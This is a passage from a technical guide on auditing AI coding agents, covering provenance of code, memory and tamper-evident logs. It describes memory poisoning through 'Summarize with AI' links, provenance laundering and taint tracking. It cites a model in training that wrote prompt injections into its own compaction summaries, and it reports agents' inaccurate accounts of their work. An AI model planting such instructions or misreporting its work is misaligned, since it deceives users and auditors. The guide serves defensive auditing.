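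The choice can differ from segment to segment. In the database case, the 5,000 tokens of code are already in version control, so a hash and a commit identifier are usually enough. If the agent read uncommitted edits, the hash will not match the committed file, and the harness should save the text. It should also save the other 7,000 tokens, because someone may edit or delete the design note and the wiki page, and the vendor controls its own documentation.

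How long a team keeps a run's record should depend on what the run produced. Ideally, the team would keep the record of the session that wrote the design note for as long as any agent can still read the note. If privacy rules require deleting the raw text sooner, the team can still keep the hashes, sources and step links. An auditor could then establish which run wrote the note and which files it had read, but could no longer replay the run.

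## Tracing code to the agent and session that wrote it

A commit identifier shows which version of the code an agent read, but not who wrote that code. In the running example, the team believes that people wrote all 5,000 tokens of it. The usual check is `git blame`, a command in the version-control system Git that shows the last commit to change each line of a file and that commit's author. When a developer commits an agent's work from their own machine, Git normally records the developer as the author, so `git blame` shows the same name for the agent's lines and the developer's. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) notes that `git blame` can show that a line changed, but not whether a person, an AI or both changed it.

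Suppose the agent recommended a new database library because the code is full of workarounds for the old one. If the agent wrote those workarounds itself last spring, they are weaker evidence against the old library than they appear to be.

### Trailers, notes and transcripts

The simplest way to trace code to an agent is to name the agent in the commit. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes how commits from its cloud-based agent list Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as the co-author. A *trailer*, a labelled line at the end of the commit message, links to the session's logs. GitHub calls the link permanent, but an auditor should still check how long the logs are kept.

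Trailers can also hold reasons. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes using them to record constraints, rejected alternatives and anything the author did not test. A later reader could then see that an agent had considered keeping the old library, and why it decided against that. If the agent wrote the trailer, though, the reason is a declared link. Stetsenko concedes that the format does not solve the trust problem, and he outlines a trial but has not run it.

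A trailer applies to the whole commit, even if a developer wrote 40 of its 200 lines. More detailed records often go in a *git note*, which is text attached to a commit but stored separately, so adding one doesn't change the commit's hash. An ordinary clone doesn't download notes, so an auditor who forgets to fetch them may wrongly conclude that there are none.

The session transcript is the most detailed record, because it can also show what the agent read before it wrote a line.

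All three records can lose their link to the code, often when developers tidy the commit history. A *squash* combines several commits into one, and a *rebase* replays commits on top of a different version of the project.

| Record | Smallest unit | Where it is | A common way to lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | One commit | In the commit message | Someone squashes the commits and writes a new message |
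| Git note | One line, if the note lists line ranges | In the repository, apart from the commit | A rebase gives the commit a new identifier, or nobody pushes the notes |
| Session transcript | One tool call | On the developer's machine or a vendor's server | The retention period ends |

### An Agent Trace record

Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, published *Agent Trace* (2026) in January as a draft standard for line-level records. Cognition, another maker of coding agents, supports the standard in its own *Agent Trace* (2026), which lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the other backers. An Agent Trace record is a short statement of who wrote which lines and, despite the name, not a record of the events in a run.

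The draft's main example identifies the Git revision and the tool, then gives these details for one file:

- Contributor: an AI, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the model
- Range: lines 42 to 67
- Conversation: a web address
- Content hash: `murmur3:9f2e8a1b`

A contributor can be human, AI, mixed or unknown. "Mixed" covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. The example also attributes part of a second file to GPT-4o, with the same conversation address. One conversation can therefore involve several models, so an auditor whose system boundary covers only one model needs to check the contributor of each range.

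Finding the conversation behind a line takes three steps:

1. Run `git blame`, or its equivalent in another version-control system, to find the revision that last changed the line.
2. Look up the trace record for that revision and file.
3. Find the range that contains the line, and follow its conversation address.

The line numbers refer to the recorded revision of the file. If someone has since added ten lines at the top, line 75 today was line 65 in that revision, so a search for line 75 would miss the range from 42 to 67.

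The lookup can also fail because both the revision and the conversation address are optional. The smallest record in the draft's appendix shows only that some AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file.

Even a full record covers what the agent wrote but not what it read. In PROV's terms, the record attributes code to an agent, but the *used* links are in the conversation, if anyone has kept it. Cognition sees linking to the conversation instead of including it as an advantage, because this helps keep personal information out of the record. But the evidence of what the agent read then depends on whoever stores the conversations.

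Cursor leaves storage to each implementation, which might use local files, git notes or a database. It also doesn't specify how to handle rebases and merges. If an agent writes code by running a script, Cursor suggests comparing snapshots of the files from before and after the script runs.

The content hash is there to find code that has moved. The example uses MurmurHash3, a fast hash that offers no protection against someone deliberately constructing a second text with the same value. At eight hexadecimal digits, it is also short, with 2³² possible values. In a repository with 100,000 different recorded ranges, the expected number of pairs that match by accident is:

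(100,000 × 99,999 / 2) / 2³² ≈ 1.2

A non-cryptographic hash is good enough for a search, because the auditor can compare the texts afterwards, but it can't prove that nobody altered the code. The format accepts any hash, so a tool could store a cryptographic one such as SHA-256 instead.

The draft's schema also conflicts with its example records. The schema accepts two-part version numbers, such as "1.0", but the examples use "0.1.0". This conflict appears in the January copy in Cursor's GitHub repository and remains in the current text on the specification's website, even in the record labeled as valid. The software package *vtcode-exec-events 0.100.3* also uses "0.1.0". An auditor who imports records with a strict schema checker should examine the rejected records before concluding that any are missing.

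### How Git AI and Tracybot decide who wrote a line

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, relies on agents to report their own edits. It installs hooks that run before and after each of an agent's tool calls. After an edit, a hook saves what changed and marks it as the agent's. If a developer changes the code between those calls, Git AI marks those changes as human. When the developer commits, Git AI combines these records into a git note that maps line ranges to sessions and gives the address of each transcript.

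Git AI's method works only as long as its developers recognise every agent's editing tools. It never guesses from the style of the code, which they call an "anti-pattern". According to Git AI's *Changelog*, AI edits went untracked without any warning when Copilot's command-line tool and the Codex desktop app renamed their tools, and again when Cursor added a new one. An earlier fault attributed lines between an agent's edits to a human. Git AI may therefore show a line as human only because no agent reported it.

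Git AI now links a line of code to the exact tool call that produced it. It used to link the line only to a session, which might have covered hours of unrelated work. If the harness has kept a full trace, an auditor can go from the tool call to the request before it and read the context in which the agent wrote the line.

According to its website, Git AI is now part of OpenAI. OpenAI therefore owns a tool that attributes code to its own agent and to competitors' agents, and an auditor who relies on the tool should disclose this.

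*Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compares snapshots instead. The tool saves the developer's files as a hidden commit just before an agent edits them, saves them again just afterwards, and attributes the difference to the agent. When the developer commits, a git note links the commit to the relevant snapshots.

Tracybot also saves the discussion behind the change. The prompt that triggered an edit may be as short as "go with the first option", so the tool groups that prompt with the earlier planning prompts and the agent's responses. For Claude Code and Codex, it treats up to five earlier prompts as planning if they changed no files. An auditor looking for a decision the developer made six prompts earlier would have to open the full transcript.

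People then edit what the agent wrote. Tracybot compares the old and new versions of each changed block using BLEU, a score for overlapping sequences of words, and keeps the agent as the author if the score is above 0.75. The threshold treats small and large blocks differently. Take the standard form of BLEU, which counts sequences of one to four words, and a block of n different words. If a developer replaces one word near the middle, the score is:

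BLEU = [(n − 5)(n − 7) / (n(n − 2))]^(1/4)

This comes to 0.66 for a block of 10 words and 0.86 for a block of 20. The same edit would make the developer the author of the shorter block and leave the agent as the author of the longer one. The word might also reverse a condition and cause a bug. An auditor tracing a fault should therefore compare the snapshots directly.

In a survey of 24 people, more than 83% agreed with Tracybot's attribution in four of five scenarios. The participants judged screenshots and never used the tool, and 19 of them had at most two years of professional experience. The result suggests that the threshold matches what people think is fair, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Some participants thought that attributing code to either a human or an agent was too simple when both had worked on it.

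### Squashes, rebases and moved files

A Git commit's identifier is a hash of its content and its parent commit. A rebase therefore creates new commits with new identifiers, while the notes stay attached to the old ones. Git AI rewrites the notes to match the new commits, typically within 5 to 100 milliseconds, and merges them when someone squashes a branch. Tracybot merges its snapshot chains and attaches a new note. Jujutsu, another version-control system, gives each change an identifier that stays the same after a rebase, and Agent Trace can store that identifier instead of a commit hash.

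Moving the notes is error-prone. Git AI's *Attribution coverage and better prompt telemetry* (2026), a list of fixes from April, includes one for rebases that dropped notes or wrote them onto unrelated merge commits. In June, Git AI (2026) reported that several teams had notes lost or misattributed after squashes, rebases and contributions from forks (separate copies of a repository). In repositories that receive about 1,000 commits an hour, competing updates could also make some users' notes disappear. The developers have since rewritten this part of the tool and now test it with random sequences of history changes. They still list `git mv`, the command for moving or renaming a file, as a known gap.

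A misplaced note can do more harm than a missing one, because it leads the auditor to the wrong session with no sign of an error. The auditor can catch this by opening the transcript and checking that the agent made an edit containing the line. If it didn't, the note belongs to other code.

Even a correct note can be hard to find after someone reformats a file. `git blame` then points to the reformatting commit, whose record may name a developer or nobody. The content hash doesn't help, since new spacing produces a new hash. The auditor can have `git blame` ignore changes in spacing and search for lines copied from other files, but these options miss some cases.

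### Tracing a codebase block by block

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) examines how much an auditor can learn from Git history and transcripts alone. Its test case is Extractor, a tool that recovers message formats from compiled Apple software. Claude wrote all of Extractor over several weeks, including 21,000 lines of program code and a test suite of similar size. The history covers 210 commits, 25 sessions and 678 user instructions.

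Leith's tracing program works as follows:

1. Divide each function into *blocks*, starting a new one wherever the program can branch or begin handling an error.
2. Ask Git for the history of the block's lines. The earliest commit is the block's origin, and later commits are revisions.
3. If Git finds no history, check whether someone moved the block out of a larger file. Git recognises a renamed file by comparing whole files, so it misses a move of only part of one. Search the earlier file for the block's text.
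4. If the text is too short or common to identify the block, search for the name of the function around it. Accept a match only if the block's text is inside that function and one commit touched both the old file and the new one.
5. Repeat the trace from the earlier location. If several functions share the name, report the block as unresolved.

Partial moves were the most common kind of reorganisation in Extractor, so adding the fallback search by function name greatly reduced the share of unresolved blocks, from 11.4% to 0.4%. A later passage in the paper gives the remainder as 1.9%, and Leith does not explain the difference. For the 1,848 blocks in his results, that is the difference between about 7 unresolved blocks and about 35. Both numbers are small, but anyone who cites the method's accuracy should report both percentages.

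Leith found the session behind a commit by searching the transcripts for the command that created the commit. He then learned the reason for the change from the instructions and responses around that command. This method required only the transcripts, with no special recorder set up beforehand.

Tracing a block of code to its original commit is mechanical, but the reason for the commit has to be inferred. Leith had two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (run through Codex), classify what prompted each commit. Both attributed about 90% of the blocks to work that wasn't a reaction to a failure. Their classifications differed more on the details. GPT-5.6 Sol attributed 38.2% of the blocks to commits that arose from studying the compiled software, compared with 26.8% for Claude.

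### Mistakes that never reached a commit

Git records only committed changes, so an agent can write faulty code, see a test fail and fix the fault without leaving a trace in the history. To find such cases, Leith searched the transcripts for a failed test followed by an edit and then a pass on an overlapping set of tests. Claude sometimes produced the same pattern by breaking code on purpose to check that a test would fail, so Leith had a model read each episode. A person then checked every episode the model classified as a defect and corrected two mistakes.

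In 15 of the 105 times Claude generated code (14.3%), it made a real error and fixed it before committing. Eight of the errors were in the tests, four were in the program, and in three cases Claude changed the program correctly but failed to update a test. With only 105 cases, the rate is quite uncertain. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 9% to 22%. The method detects only errors that a test caught.

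The sample would have been larger, but Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, and Leith discovered this too late to save some of them. An auditor can lose transcripts the same way, even if every commit remains intact. Transcripts can also contain duplicates, because Claude Code writes earlier events again each time it compacts a session. Leith removed these by event identifier, without which an auditor might count one edit several times.

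### The agent's own account of the code

An auditor who finds the right session will also find the agent's explanations of what it did. Leith measured how often such statements were accurate. He split Claude's 678 responses into components and kept the 6,818 readers would be most likely to notice, such as conclusions and summary tables. The two models then scored a sample of about 3,900 of these against the code, the transcripts and the later history.

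| Kind of statement | Accurate, scored by Claude | Accurate, scored by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reported fact | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| Explanation of existing code | 91.1% | 89.5% |
| Diagnosis of a problem's cause | 89.3% | 90.5% |
| Proposed fix | 79.4% | 79.8% |

The last row understates Claude's accuracy because it counts every proposal the user chose not to adopt as inaccurate. Without those, proposed fixes were 93.4% accurate when Claude scored them and 92.2% when GPT-5.6 Sol did. When all proposals are excluded, 21.6% to 23.0% of responses contained at least one inaccurate component. A person checked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the kind of statement.

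An auditor should compare an agent's explanations with its tool results. For example, Claude wrote that four functions were "called millions of times", although it had counted the calls 33 seconds earlier and the highest count was 296,681.

Such statements can also return to an agent's context. Git AI's `/ask` command answers questions about code from the transcript of the session that wrote it. The project's GitHub documentation, *git-ai*, recommends having agents use the command whenever they plan a change. This can give an agent requirements that it couldn't learn from the code alone, but the agent may also read its own old, mistaken diagnosis and build on it. An auditor should therefore treat text retrieved this way as self-produced context.

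### What one project can show

Extractor is evidence that almost every block of a real program can be traced to its origin, and that commits alone omit much of an agent's work. The error rates are less likely to hold elsewhere, because they come from one Python project on an unusual task, written by models from one family. A team that gives an agent vaguer instructions or has fewer tests might see very different rates.

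Claude wrote all of the project's code, so the tracing program also didn't have to separate an agent's lines from a person's, which is the hardest part of attribution. Someone using the program on code written by both would still need a record of who wrote the code in each original commit.

According to Leith, two larger public datasets don't fill this gap. SWE-chat links session transcripts to commits in 205 repositories, but the median repository has only eight sessions, and 17.6% have just one. In 57.1% of the repositories, no commits are AI-authored, and the highest share in any repository is 55.6%. AIDev, which ends on 1 August 2025, is far larger, with 932,791 pull requests (proposed changes) by five agents in 116,211 repositories. It contains details of the pull requests and commits but no transcripts, so researchers can't use it to study what the agents had read.

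### Lines without a record

When no record survives, an auditor can ask the developers, but their answers may be unreliable. For *Choose Your Own Adventure*, Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed eight developers who use AI tools, and participants described difficulty telling AI-generated code from their own. One was annoyed when new AI code got mixed in with their uncommitted work. This evidence is thin because the participants were all in their twenties, came from local online groups and personal contacts, and described their experience without being tested. The study gives no error rate, and it concerns people's own code, which should be easier to recognise than a colleague's.

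Voluntary labels are no substitute for tracing. Albu and colleagues cite research finding that few developers credit AI tools for code, especially after editing it. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which reviewers read code differently once it carried an AI label. That is a reason to provide labels, but the study doesn't establish whether reviewers could have identified the code without them. Inferring the author from the style of the code is a separate technique with its own errors.

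For the database recommendation, the auditor should start from the exact revision that the agent read and fetch the notes along with the code. The auditor should then trace each passage to its original commit and check any trailer or note against the transcript. The same steps work for rule files such as AGENTS.md if the team keeps them in the repository.

Any line without a reliable record should be marked "unknown", even if `git blame` prints a developer's name beside it. The design note and the wiki page already account for 5,000 self-produced tokens out of 12,000, or 42%. If the auditor could not establish who wrote 1,000 tokens of the code, they should report the self-produced share as 42% to 50%.

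## Following content through memory, summaries and other agents

The design note counts as self-produced because the agent wrote it, but the agent may have taken parts of it from someone else. Suppose the note estimates that the switch will take three weeks, and the agent got that number from a page on the vendor's website claiming that most teams finish in that time. The vendor wants the switch to look easy, so the team would trust the estimate less if it knew the source.

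The estimate could reach the recommendation like this. In the first session, the agent reads the vendor's page. The session grows long, the harness compacts it, and the model's summary includes "migration: about three weeks". The agent copies this into the design note. A month later, a new session retrieves the note, and the agent passes the estimate to a second agent that it has asked to review the plan. Each step needs its own link:

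| Step | Link to write | What the auditor sees without it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The first session *used* the page (address, time, saved text) | An estimate with no outside source |
| Summarise | The sentence *was derived from* one passage on the page | A list of everything the session read, any of which could be the source |
| Store | The first session generated the note, and the estimate in it derives from the summary | A file with a date and no history |
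| Retrieve | The second session *used* this version of the note | The current note, which someone may have edited since |
| Pass on | The message derives from the note, and the second agent *used* the message | Two agents that seem to have reached the same estimate separately |

The harness can log most transfers of content as it runs, because it fetches the pages, loads the notes and delivers the messages. Summaries are harder to trace, because a model reads thousands of tokens and writes a few hundred, and the harness records only the input and output. Either the model identifies which passage each sentence came from, or someone has to infer it later.

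A gap at the last step is especially misleading. If the second agent replies that three weeks seems realistic, its reply enters the first agent's context as a tool result. The first agent now has its own note, the wiki page and a reviewer's agreement, which all come from one sentence on a sales page.

### Stored text that loses its source

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep state between sessions. It describes two ways the origin of stored text is lost. In one, *provenance-role collapse*, the memory contains plain text without attribution, and the agent credits a fact to the wrong source.

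The term comes from *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which defines it a little differently. In that paper, collapse happens when a system merges fragments that have different origins or roles, or treats several mentions of one thing as separate things. In its example, a system is asked how many screenplays Joanna has written. The memory has passages about her first screenplay, a later project and a recent work, and without links between them the system may count the same screenplay more than once.

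Their remedy, MEMIR, separates verbatim passages, search cues (such as names and dates) and claims. Only claims can serve as facts, and every claim x needs support from at least one verbatim passage in the stored set S:

∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S

An auditor can then open the passage behind any claim. The rule guarantees that each claim has a pointer, but the pointer may be wrong because a language model writes the claims. On BEAM-100K, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, MEMIR averaged 48.3 and the next-best system averaged 40.7. These scores are for answering questions, so they don't show how often either system lost a source.

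In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the loss directly, using 350 pairs of conversation histories they had built. In each pair, the user states a fact or a decision in one history, while in the other the same claim comes from a tool, a third party or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. A model then condensed each history into memory entries. The researchers counted a failure whenever an entry implied more authority than its source had, for example if a tool's observation became the user's decision.

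They combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models and found failures in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception stored none of the claims that the user hadn't made. Overall, the models stored only 26.0% of such claims, but about two-thirds of those stored (17.8% of the total) gained authority they shouldn't have.

Much of this is avoidable. When the instructions forced the models to keep a marked claim, the failure rate was 55.8%. It fell to 9.9% when the instructions also required them to preserve who said it, how certain the statement was and whether the user had endorsed it. The models still stored almost as many claims as before.

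In another test, Zhan and colleagues stored a label with each entry according to who had sent the main message behind it. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%, while success on legitimate tasks barely changed (39.7% and 40.0%). The histories all came from customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies, so the rate of unauthorised actions may be higher in other settings.

All of this can happen without an attacker. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) traces false permissions to an agent's own memory updates. The agent mistakes a restatement of a permission for a change to it, or fails to store a real change. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how text from a web page or an email can later appear to be the user's own history. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory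 Pollution* (2026) draws a comparison with the sleeper effect, in which a claim still influences people after they have forgotten that its source was unreliable.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that checking the wording of a retrieved entry cannot recover provenance that an earlier step discarded.

### Several sources merged into one statement

Ding and colleagues call the second failure *corroboration laundering*, in which a summary merges many sourced episodes into one unsourced statement. Suppose the agent's memory contains the vendor's three-week figure, a forum post quoting the vendor, and the agent's own note. A routine clean-up replaces them with "Several sources put the migration at three weeks." The auditor can no longer see that the figure in all three entries came from the vendor.

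The survey cites no original paper for this failure. The closest is Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), which covers three ways for text to gain trust without anyone's consent: the agent summarises it, a trusted tool repeats it, or someone manufactures corroboration for it. Louck gives each note the lowest trust level among its sources, on a scale from untrusted through agent to trusted. Rewriting a note can't raise its level. Only a set number of independent trusted parties, or the user's fresh approval for one particular action, can do that. Louck verified this in a formal model with 3,270 reachable states.

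In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), Louck also reports a proof that no defence based on content or lineage is sound against such laundering, so the system has to fix the origin when it writes the entry. Auditors therefore have a reason to give more weight to an origin recorded at the time than to a lineage reconstructed later.

The guarantee applies to consequential actions, such as a payment. Louck excludes text that only biases an answer and has the system display that text's provenance instead. Most recommendations are answers of this kind, so their protection depends on someone reading the displayed provenance.

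Agents without a memory feature can also lose track of where content came from. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) notes that every long session goes through compaction, and that the summariser must process the entire context. A memory manager chooses what to store, so software can check content at that point. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* cites an OpenAI report of a model in training that wrote prompt injections (instructions planted in text that a model will later read) into its own compaction summaries. An operator should therefore keep the text that each summary replaced.

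### Labels that follow the content

A single trust level is compact, but an auditor can't learn from it who the sources were. *Label propagation* keeps that information by giving each derived item d the labels of all its parents:

L(d) = L(p₁) ∪ L(p₂) ∪ … ∪ L(pₙ)

Suppose the agent summarises three sources:

- The vendor's page, labelled {vendor}
- A test log, labelled {tests}
- The agent's old note, labelled {agent, vendor} because the agent read the vendor's page before writing it

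The summary's label, {vendor, tests, agent}, shows the auditor that the vendor contributed, but not that two of the three sources depend on the vendor. To count independent sources, the auditor needs the links as well as the labels.

The label also covers too much. A sentence in the summary that reports only the test results still carries the vendor's label. Since labels never drop off, they spread with each round of summarising. Suppose that 5% of an agent's notes carry the vendor's label, and that each new note draws on five notes from the previous round. If the labels fall independently, the marked share after n rounds is:

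1 − 0.95^(5ⁿ)

That is 23% after one round, 72% after two and 99.8% after three. A search for notes with vendor influence would then return nearly every note. Security researchers call this *label creep*. The label "agent" stops being useful even sooner, because the agent writes every note. Naming the session in which the agent wrote the note is more informative.

Labeling sentences instead of whole documents can slow label creep, and so can copying fewer labels. Zhan and colleagues used only the main message behind each entry, which would drop two of the three sources in a merged summary. Other researchers copy labels only from inputs that they estimate influenced the output. Such rules reduce surplus labels but leave more labels missing, so an audit report should name the rule the system used.

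### Tracking origins through a paraphrase

Security researchers have long tracked untrusted data through programs by following values from one memory location to the next. Wang and colleagues point out that the same retrieved passage is "evidence" to citation researchers and a "taint source" to security researchers. In an agent, a model can reword the passage completely or act on it without repeating any of it.

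Fides, an information-flow system (Costa et al., 2025), labels the tools that bring in data and those that act on the world, and enforces rules about what may flow between them. According to *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen et al., 2026), Fides treats the existence of a path between two such tools as strong evidence that content flowed along it. But an agent that researches a topic and then writes a report always has such a path, regardless of which pages it used.

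Their own system, NeuroTaint, audits the log after the run:

1. Build a graph of the tool calls. When the agent stores something, save its origin labels with it, and restore them when a later session retrieves it.
2. When the agent takes an action, look for the source's content in it. Check first for a unique marker that NeuroTaint added to the source text, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, and finally for similar meaning in smaller chunks of the source.
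3. If nothing matches, ask a model whether the agent would have taken the same action if a neutral placeholder had replaced the source.

The third step is for text that changes a decision without appearing in the result. However, the published prompt, as worded, has a model predict what the agent would have done, which is weaker evidence than a replay. The marker in the second step also changes what the agent reads, so the record of the context should include the marker.

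Cai and colleagues tested both systems on TaintBench, their benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content reaches or influences the action in half of the scenarios.

| | NeuroTaint | Fides |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall (share of real flows found) | 0.935 | 0.540 |
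| F1 (precision and recall combined) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

Fides performed at about chance level, but this result isn't a fair measure of it. Cai and colleagues built both the benchmark and the competing system, and Fides is designed to block risky flows, not to explain them afterwards. Fides also raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, possibly because of a problem with how it was connected, and those four account for 40 of its 92 misses. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark that scores whether an action was unsafe, both systems had an F1 of at least 0.99.

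NeuroTaint performed worse on memory. It found only 7 of 10 flows in Mem0, a memory system for agents, which was its lowest rate in any framework. In 10 of its 13 misses overall, repeated paraphrasing or a delay in memory had weakened the resemblance to the source. Most of its false alarms involved an action on the same topic as the source, or facts the model could have learned in training.

An auditor would also see a higher proportion of false alarms in practice, because probably fewer than half of the cases in a log involve a real flow. If 5% did and NeuroTaint's error rates stayed the same, only 38% of its alarms would be right. Its output is best used as a list of links to check.

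### Companies that plant entries in an assistant's memory

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported a practice it calls "AI recommendation poisoning". A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website, and the button's link also contains an instruction for the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, the saved entry may affect its advice weeks later, after the user has forgotten the button.

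Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. The post's summary gives the number as "over 50". All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many entries assistants stored or how many recommendations changed. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It also doesn't say how many links it reviewed in total, so nobody can calculate how common the practice is.

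Labels based on the speaker's role can fail here. The link fills in the user's prompt, so a harness may log the request as the user's own words. The policy that Zhan and colleagues used trusts direct statements by the user, so it would then give the planted entry the highest label.

Ding and colleagues propose that a memory record should have eight fields, among them its provenance, its scope and links to the decisions it influenced. They find that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content. To find a planted entry, an auditor needs at least the following:

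- The full prompt that led to the entry, and whether the user typed it, pasted it or opened a link that supplied it
- The link's address and the page or email that contained it
- The session and time, and whether the user approved the entry
- Whether the entry is a fact, a preference or an instruction about future answers
- Every later response whose context included the entry

With these fields, the auditor can list all entries that came from links and promote a company, then find the recommendations that need review. The approval field matters because users rarely see entries being added. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, 96% of which the system had created without the user's authorisation.

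Microsoft advises security teams to search their email, chat and click logs for URLs that point to AI assistants and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". The search tool it describes covers up to 30 days of raw data, but a memory entry can last much longer. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but that yields only a declared link.

### Deleting from a history that nobody may change

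Deleting a planted entry, or one that a user has asked to have forgotten, is often not enough, because its content may survive in summaries, search indexes, cached prompts and other agents' memories. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which supposedly forgotten information resurfaced when someone asked about it indirectly. Some systems "forget" an entry only by lowering its priority, so the right query can still retrieve it.

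Auditors, on the other hand, want a history that nobody can rewrite. Ding and colleagues describe a 2025 design by Wright that stores memory in an append-only ledger, which keeps every revision. Honouring a deletion request would break the append-only rule. They conclude that the field has not resolved this conflict between auditing and deletion, but they discuss two partial remedies.

MemLineage, by Ouyang and Hou, records which entries derive from which, so that a deletion can reach everything derived from the deleted entry. It assumes that the graph of these links is complete and has no loops, although agents that delegate to each other can create harmless loops. Zhao and colleagues propose first withdrawing everything derived from a deleted source, then republishing only what passes a check. In the three-source example, deleting the vendor's page would immediately withdraw the summary.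 The agent could then write a new one from the test log and the parts of its old note that don't depend on the vendor.

Neither remedy works if careless summarising has already destroyed the links it needs. Label creep also makes both remedies disruptive. In the earlier calculation, deleting the vendor's page after the second round of summarising would mean withdrawing 72% of the notes.

An operator can also store the history and the content separately. The append-only log contains only identifiers, times, links and keyed hashes, while the text is kept in ordinary storage with a separate key for each segment. To honour a deletion request, the operator deletes the text and its key and records the deletion in the log. An auditor can still see that the summary had three sources and that one has been deleted. The log has to be free of personal data, because a file path containing a customer's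 name, for example, would stay there permanently.

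## Protecting the record and finding what is missing

An append-only log is only useful if an auditor can tell that nobody has rewritten it. The operator usually stores the log, and may also have the most to lose from an audit. A reliable record needs three properties:

- Integrity: nobody has altered an entry.
- Completeness: no entry is missing.
- Truth: each entry was correct when the software or person wrote it.

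A log can have one of these without the others. For instance, every entry might be true and unaltered even though someone removed the only entry that mattered.

### A hash chain with five records

A *hash chain* ties each record to the one before it. The software computes a hash from the record's content and the previous record's hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the session that produced the design note left five records:

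1. The agent reads the vendor's page.
2. The agent starts a trial migration to the new library.
3. The trial migration fails.
4. The agent writes the design note.
5. The session ends.

The software hashes the starting value together with record 1 to get h(1), then hashes h(1) together with record 2 to get h(2), and so on. The latest hash, h(5), is the *head* of the chain and depends on all five records. To check the log, an auditor repeats the calculation and compares each result with the stored hash.

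Now someone changes record 3 to "The trial migration succeeds" but leaves the stored hashes alone. The auditor's h(3) no longer matches, and because it feeds into h(4) and h(5), they don't match either. (An auditor who starts each step from the stored previous hash gets a single failure, at record 3, which helps to locate the edit.)

Someone more careful deletes record 3 and *reseals* the chain, recalculating every hash after the gap. The table shows both cases, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

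| Record | Original hash | Auditor's result after the edit | Auditor's result after deletion and resealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads page | 4e1a | 4e1a, passes | 4e1a, passes |
| 2. Starts trial | b07c | b07c, passes | b07c, passes |
| 3. Trial fails | 92d5 | 5ab1, fails | No record |
| 4. Writes note | 1f88 | e920, fails | 6d3f, passes |
| 5. Session ends | c3e6 | 07d4, fails | a812, passes |

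After the deletion, every check passes, and the log shows the agent starting a trial migration and then writing its note. Removing the newest records is even easier because it requires no resealing. Without record 5, the first four still form a valid chain.

On its own, a hash chain protects only against accidental damage and against people who can change a record but not the hashes that follow. An operator who can reseal the chain after deleting a record can also reseal it after editing one. The documentation for *halo-record*, an open-source logging tool, acknowledges that a chain held by the operator can't prove that no records are missing, but it overstates the protection against edits by claiming that the chain proves nobody edited or reordered the records.

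A failed check doesn't always mean tampering. The developers of *waxseal*, a small logging library, describe a production system that added fields to its hashed records without marking the new format's version. Every old record then failed verification.

### Storing the count and the latest hash elsewhere

The remedy for resealing is a *witness*, a party outside the operator's control that stores evidence of the log's state at a given time. The number of records and the head hash are enough. Suppose a witness stored "5, c3e6" when the session ended. After the deletion, the log has four records and the head hash a812, so neither value matches. The operator could add a filler record to restore the count to five, but the head hash still wouldn't match.

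The auditor can also use the count to find which hash to check later. When the log has grown to 900 records, the fifth hash should still be c3e6.

The witness never needs to see the text, so a client or an insurer could fill the role. The witness protects only the records that were in the log at its last visit. If it had last stored "2, b07c", the operator could delete record 3 and reseal the chain, and the witness's stored values would still match. A witness also can't detect an event that the software never recorded.

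### Finding one record among a million

Checking one record in a chain against a witnessed head is slow because the auditor also has to process every later record. In a log of a million records, the auditor would process half a million on average, many of which may concern other customers. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight records, the software hashes each record, then combines the eight hashes in pairs to get four, then two, and finally one, called the root. The witness stores the root.

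To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the operator supplies three hashes: that of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final result equals the root. Eight records need three hashes because 2³ = 8. For a million records:

2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so 20 hashes are enough

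20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

Ten million records would need only 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

A Merkle proof shows that a record is in the log, but not that the log is complete. The team could prove that the log contains the design note and still have left out the failed trial. To detect later deletions, someone has to check that each new tree extends the previous one. A draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, assigns this check to witnesses. They check that successive roots are consistent, countersign them, and publish the countersignatures outside the control of the service that keeps the log.

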